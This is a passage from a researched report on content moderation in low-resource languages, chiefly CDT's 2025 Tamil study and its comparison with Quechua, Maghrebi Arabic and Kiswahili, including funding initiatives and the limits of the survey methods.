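Support for the idea has grown faster than identifiable funding. In *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (2025), Cohere researchers urged policymakers to support the creation of multilingual datasets. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that only a few countries were actively investing in national datasets or ways of sharing data. More were paying for data centres and chips. The known sums for national language models are often small. Lawfare lists $7.4 million for Taiwan's and about $560,000 from the Swedish government for Sweden's. The AI4D Africa programme, through which foreign governments and research institutes support local AI research centres, is closer to the 2023 proposal.

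At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, AI companies voluntarily committed to testing their models in multiple languages. In April, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) welcomed this as "a massive step forward" in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, but warned that it could become a box-ticking exercise without investment in research, multilingual systems and local expertise. They also suggested that companies consider smaller models for groups of related languages as an alternative to the single model for every language that Bhatia had criticised since 2023.

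The largest initiative so far dates from 21 September 2026, when 60 organisations promised to work together on AI for underrepresented languages. According to the Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026), they aim to enable 3.4 billion people to use AI in their own language and voice within five years. The signatories include Masakhane and AI4Bharat as well as Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation.

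Like the 2023 commentary, their joint statement, the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, calls the work a "public good" and asks for investment in local research. If the companies keep their promises, sharing the work would reduce the free-rider problem. The statement also promises open licences and "data sovereignty", but doesn't explain what happens when a community does not want its data to be open.

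The announcement gives no budget for languages. ABC News' *Gates Foundation launches coalition for more representative language data sets for AI* (2026) reports that the foundation had committed $1 billion to AI the week before, but for health, education and farming generally. Google was already funding Project Vaani, which aims to collect more than 150,000 hours of speech from every district of India. The coalition plans to settle its structure and governance over the coming year. Neither its announcement nor its joint statement mentions content moderation, which is what Nicholas and Bhatia had sought the money for.

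## The 2025 studies of moderation in Tamil and three other languages

Late in 2023, soon after the commentary appeared, CDT began asking users, moderators and company staff how moderation works in practice. It chose four low-resource languages: Maghrebi Arabic (the dialects of Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia), Kiswahili (Swahili), Tamil, and Quechua, a group of Indigenous languages in South America. A $502,500 grant paid for the work, according to the Internet Society Foundation's *Content moderation systems in indigenous and other languages of the Majority World*.

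Bhatia is the first author of the Tamil study, *Moderating Tamil Content on Social Media* (Bhatia and Elswah, 2025), which appeared in May. Tamil has more than 80 million speakers, most of them in southern India and Sri Lanka. The study used a survey of 147 frequent social media users, 17 interviews, and an online roundtable with 10 computing experts.

The Centre for Internet & Society in Bangalore circulated the survey, as did interviewees who had belonged to Tamil online communities. The researchers also posted it on a Tamil forum on Reddit. Respondents could answer in English or Tamil, and CDT offered them $10. All but nine respondents lived in India, so the researchers also interviewed Sri Lankan Tamils and invited them to the roundtable. The interviewees included moderators, policy staff at Western and Indian companies, creators and digital rights advocates. The interviews were in English,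 with some Hindi, so they probably missed people who speak only Tamil.

### Why Tamil is hard for software

Formal written Tamil often uses different words from spoken Tamil, which has no standard grammar and varies with region and education. On social media, people mostly write as they speak, so a filter trained on government documents and classical literature has to moderate a different kind of Tamil from the kind in its training data.

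Tamil also builds long words by joining shorter ones. Bhatia and Elswah give the example of a single word that means "an attempt of struggle at a mathematical institution". Speakers can form so many such words that a dataset will miss many of them. Speakers also mix English into their Tamil, as in "super-a-irukku", which describes something as great. Many spell Tamil by sound in Latin letters because Tamil keyboards are harder to find.

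Even less text exists in Sri Lankan Tamil than in Indian Tamil. A 1956 law that made Sinhalese the only official language held back publishing in Tamil, and the burning of the Jaffna Library in 1981 destroyed about 97,000 volumes.

Some users deliberately change words or spellings to get past a filter, a practice called "algospeak". Someone who wants to call another user a dog may use the classical Tamil word instead of the everyday one, rearrange its letters or add an asterisk. People who share documents from Sri Lanka's civil war blur symbols or crop pictures for the same reason. A platform that gets better at detecting these tricks may therefore catch archivists as well as harassers.

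### Global, local and hybrid moderation

Most of the large US platforms in the study apply one set of rules worldwide, which Bhatia and Elswah call the global approach. These companies often assign posts to reviewers at random, so a moderator who speaks Tamil may not get Tamil posts. Reviewers may see only an English machine translation, sometimes without being told the original language. One policy lead called this a "coverage model", in which managers mostly asked whether they had enough staff and software for a language when there was a crisis.

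A few US online forums and Indian companies take a local approach. They hire Tamil speakers, adapt some rules, and let moderators raise problems with the people who write the policies. One forum moderator published an announcement whenever many users broke the same rule.

Other Indian companies have a hybrid system, with one policy for the whole country and occasional changes for a particular language. A policy lead at one company said users could not criticise Periyar, an anti-caste campaigner, on the Tamil version of its platform. The company was using local knowledge, which can help moderators recognise insults, to protect a public figure from criticism.

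*Content Moderation in the Global South*, the June 2025 comparative study by Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, reports the companies' case for global rules. Company representatives said that uniform rules are easier to apply to billions of posts, treat users equally wherever they live, and make it harder for authoritarian governments to demand exceptions. Elswah and colleagues leave open whether uniform rules do make such demands harder. The Tamil interviews give some reason to doubt it, because Bhatia and Elswah concluded from them that both Indian and Western platforms often comply with government takedown requests and tell users little about it.

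### Abuse left up and posts taken down

In the Tamil survey, 82 percent of respondents were concerned about hate speech and 81 percent about misleading content. Of the 110 who had reported a post, about 63 percent said the platform had left it up. Sixty-nine were dissatisfied or very dissatisfied with the response, and 25 were satisfied or very satisfied.

Interviewees complained especially about caste slurs. One journalist said platforms found no violation in Tamil death threats but removed the journalist's own screenshots of abuse. The 2023 report had warned about this kind of mistake.

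Platforms do act on some caste terms, though not always correctly. Meta's *Slurs in Positive Context* describes a Facebook video about Udaiya Chamar, a 19th-century Indian revolutionary. Meta removed the video because "chamar" is also a slur against Dalits, the castes at the bottom of the traditional hierarchy. After the Oversight Board raised the case, Meta admitted the error and restored the video.

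About 58 percent of the Tamil respondents said a platform had removed or restricted something they posted. When the survey asked why, 83 people answered:

- 55 chose "to silence my opinion".
- 12 said they had broken the rules.
- 11 chose political reasons.
- 3 said the platform was biased against them.
- 1 said the platform did not understand their language.
- 1 gave another reason.

A former moderator thought that posts against the government were treated the same way in Tamil and English, which is awkward for a study of language. Many interviewees did blame poor moderation on not writing in English, but they were often talking about abuse that stayed up.

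The suspicion of political silencing has some basis. The head of policy at an Indian company said its standards were largely a subset of what Indian law required, and that the company sometimes watched for particular content at the authorities' request. Governments therefore influence moderation, but the study cannot show how many of the respondents' removals resulted from that influence.

Some interviewees also suspected shadowbanning, the practice of hiding a user's posts or reducing their reach without saying so. A journalist with 54,000 followers said posts that mentioned Gaza, India's governing party or the Hindu nationalist organisation behind it got only a few likes. The practice does exist. In *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media* (Elswah, 2024), a TikTok moderator describes a "hard to find" tag that keeps a video out of search results. But posts can also get few likes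 because followers are not interested, or because a platform demotes politics in general. Meta announced in 2024 that Instagram and Threads would stop proactively recommending political content.

### Archives of the Tamil Tigers

The Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam, or Tamil Tigers, fought the Sri Lankan government until their defeat in 2009. Some governments and platforms classify them as a terrorist organisation. Interviewees said platforms had removed 1980s newspaper clippings about the Tigers and a picture of a friend holding gloriosa lilies, a flower associated with the group. One said that even photographs of shopfronts were taken down if the sign included "Prabhakaran", the name of the Tigers' leader but also a common Tamil name.

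If the name was the reason, removing the shopfront posts was clearly a mistake. The clippings are less clear-cut, because a platform might understand a clipping and still remove it under a terrorism rule that makes too little allowance for history. More Tamil training data would not fix such a rule. The interviewees did not know whether software, a moderator or a government request had led to the removals. The survey included only nine Sri Lankans, so this part of the study depends almost entirely on interviews.

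### Tools that companies do not use

Tamil speakers have been building online communities and software in their language since at least the early 2000s. Researchers have collected mixed Tamil and English text for detecting hate speech, and the Indian group Tattle maintains an open list of more than 600 slurs in Indian languages, including Tamil. But Bhatia and Elswah found that Western social media companies had little contact with Tamil computing experts.

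Indian companies told the researchers that building tools or hiring reviewers for each language was expensive. A Tamil fact-checker asked a Californian company to add Tamil to its subtitling tool and was told that Tamil speakers were under 2 percent of the world's population. This matches the 2023 commentary's point that companies see too little profit in such languages.

Cost may not be the whole explanation. After the 2019 Easter Sunday attacks in Sri Lanka, critics said one company had no software for detecting hate speech in Tamil or Sinhalese. A policy lead recalled that the company eventually deployed something called "Green Lantern", probably a hate-speech classifier, and kept it secret. The policy lead was unsure whether the company lacked resources or did not want to use them.

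Bhatia and Elswah made five recommendations:

1. Companies should consult experts on how Tamil speech differs by country, gender, caste and class.
2. They should answer user reports promptly and in the user's language.
3. Tamil speakers should check machine translations, especially for borderline posts and appeals.
4. Companies should use the slur lists and tests that Tamil researchers have built.
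5. Users should learn when and why a platform has removed a post or reduced its reach, and whether a government asked for it.

The fifth would do the most to settle the suspicions about politics, because users would no longer have to guess. The fourth needs care because one of the suggested tests, IndicMMLU-Pro, measures general language understanding, and a model could do well on it without recognising a caste slur.

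### The four languages compared

Elswah was the first author of the comparative study and the sole author of the case studies on Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili (*Moderating Kiswahili Content on Social Media*; Elswah, 2024). Bhatia contributed to both case studies. Dhanaraj Thakur wrote the fourth case study, *Moderating Quechua Content on Social Media*. Across the series, the team surveyed 562 people, interviewed 69 and held roundtables with 39 language-technology experts.

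| Language | Respondents | Had a post removed or restricted | Concerned about removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | 147 | 57.8% | 77.5% |
| Quechua | 161 | 42.2% | 69% |
| Maghrebi Arabic | 111 | 41.4% | 62% |
| Kiswahili | 143 | 22.4% | 49.6% |

In every case, companies expected moderators to review posts in dialects or from countries they did not know well. A Tunisian moderator might have to review posts from the Gulf. Nairobi contractors hire Kenyans to review posts from across East Africa, although "shoga" can mean "friend" in Tanzania and is more likely to mean "gay" in Kenya. Language experts in all four cases felt that technology companies ignored their work.

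Working conditions were another common concern. Moderators told the researchers they had about two weeks of training and then had to review 700 to 1,000 items a day, which leaves 29 to 41 seconds per item in an eight-hour shift. Most of the detail comes from the other three languages because the team could not identify the contractors that handle Tamil.

The main examples of local rules in other countries came from TikTok, which India banned in 2020. TikTok allowed Kenyan creators to post about khat, a stimulant plant, but removed such videos from Tanzania. It would keep a Tunisian video of a woman in short sleeves but remove the same video if it came from the Gulf. Because these rules follow prevailing customs, they can silence people who want to challenge those customs.

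The Tanzanian forum JamiiForums assigns posts to moderators from the country where they originate. Elswah and colleagues thought this promising, but the forum has only three million users, and nobody knows whether the method would work on a much larger platform.

Quechua speakers described too little moderation, nearly the opposite of the Tamil archivists' problem. Weak language support can evidently lead to either. Companies had translated their rules from English into Spanish and then into Quechua, and moderators let some abuse through because it had no Spanish equivalent. Some users took advantage of this by posting in Quechua what a platform might remove in Spanish.

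In the Maghreb, people wrote Arabic without its dots or used a watermelon emoji to refer to Palestine. Maghrebi and Kiswahili speakers also organised mass reporting, in which many users report the same account until the platform removes it. The comparative study lists writing Tamil in Latin script as a tactic of "resistance", although it describes people doing so "for ease and convenience".

### What the surveys can show

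The surveys are evidence of what frequent users in these networks had experienced and believed, but they do not measure how often platforms make mistakes. A removal may be correct, as 12 of the Tamil respondents conceded about their own posts. Elswah and colleagues report the removal figures under the heading "Widespread experience with content moderation errors", which goes further than the question they asked.

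The surveys recorded whether respondents had ever had a post removed, so someone who lost one post in 10,000 counts the same as someone who lost every tenth post. Calculating an error rate would require a count of moderation decisions and a way to tell which were wrong. Many respondents also write in English, French or Spanish, but the published figures do not separate removals by the language of the post. The surveys also had no comparison group of English speakers, so the results cannot show that Tamil posts are more likely than English ones to be removed.

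The samples are also unrepresentative. The 147 respondents came through a digital rights group, its contacts and a Reddit forum, so they may be more politically active than other users and more alert to censorship. The margin of error for a random sample of that size, about eight percentage points, does not apply to them. In the Quechua sample, 85 percent had a university or postgraduate degree.

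These problems also weaken the comparison between languages. Different partner organisations recruited each sample at different times, and the Maghrebi survey ran in April and May 2024, during the war in Gaza. Maghrebi respondents could choose several reasons for a removal, while the Tamil answers add up to one per person. Tamil respondents were much more likely than Kiswahili respondents to report a removal, but the difference may reflect who answered as well as how platforms behave.

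Some of the findings may not be specific to Tamil. In *Analysis of User Behaviour and Awareness of Meta's Content Moderation in India* (2025), 73.6 percent of respondents had reported content on Meta's platforms, close to the 75 percent of Tamil respondents who had reported content on any platform.

The interviews with staff are better evidence of how companies work, because they had seen the procedures from inside. But the interviewees were few and anonymous and could not speak for every platform, and even a moderator may not know why a company adopted a rule.

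To measure errors, researchers would need a sample of posts, the platform's decision on each and the judgement of people who know the language. *Who Should Set the Standards?*, a 2025 study of Arabic posts that Facebook censored during the Palestine-Israel conflict, at least examines the posts themselves. Oversight Board rulings can also confirm individual mistakes, but the Board picks too few cases to show how common errors are. In one case, it found that Meta had wrongly removed a comment on Kenyan politics containing "tugeges", a word Meta had treated as a slur.

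### Responses and follow-up

No platform is known to have replied publicly to the Tamil report. Within days of its publication, Bhatia told Tech Policy Press that it had been "really helpful" to researchers inside large technology companies who were arguing for better language support, but no company has confirmed this. She also suggested that companies set up a process for vetting and adopting local groups' datasets and slur lists, which would weaken the excuse that they cannot afford to build their own.

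Meta's general position has not changed much. In November 2025, a spokesperson told The Wire, for its article on posts during an election in the Indian state of Bihar (*Meta's Algorithms of Exclusion in Bihar*, 2025), that the company does not allow hateful conduct and had removed the posts that broke its rules. But when Bhatia and Elswah were writing, Meta was planning to rely more on user reports and less on its own detection. If reporting Tamil content works as badly as the respondents said, this change would leave more abuse online.

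Complaints about unexplained removals have continued in India. SFLC.in's *Representation regarding content moderation practices, account restrictions, and transparency*, an undated submission to Meta, documents removals, suspended WhatsApp groups and suspected shadowbanning during student protests.

In the main follow-up study, *Our Content Should Be Treated Differently*, Thakur (2026) reused the series' survey of 161 Quechua speakers and its 15 interviews to examine gender-based abuse. Among the 86 people who described what they had reported to platforms, 27.5 percent of women mentioned sexual content or harassment, compared with 4.5 percent of men.

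Thakur also collected 28,625 comments on videos by six Quechua women and classified them with a fine-tuned version of XLM-R, a multilingual model that the 2023 report discussed. The model flagged 15.3 percent as abusive. Because it was unlikely to work well in Quechua, Thakur excluded the 8,746 comments mostly in that language and counted only high-confidence results, which reduced the share to 5.9 percent.

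Even the lower figure is uncertain. The model classified about 69 percent of its test comments correctly, and many of the supposed threats were questions about where a woman lived, which could be threatening or just nosy. The data include only comments that were still online, so they show that some abuse got past the platforms but not how much the platforms had already removed.
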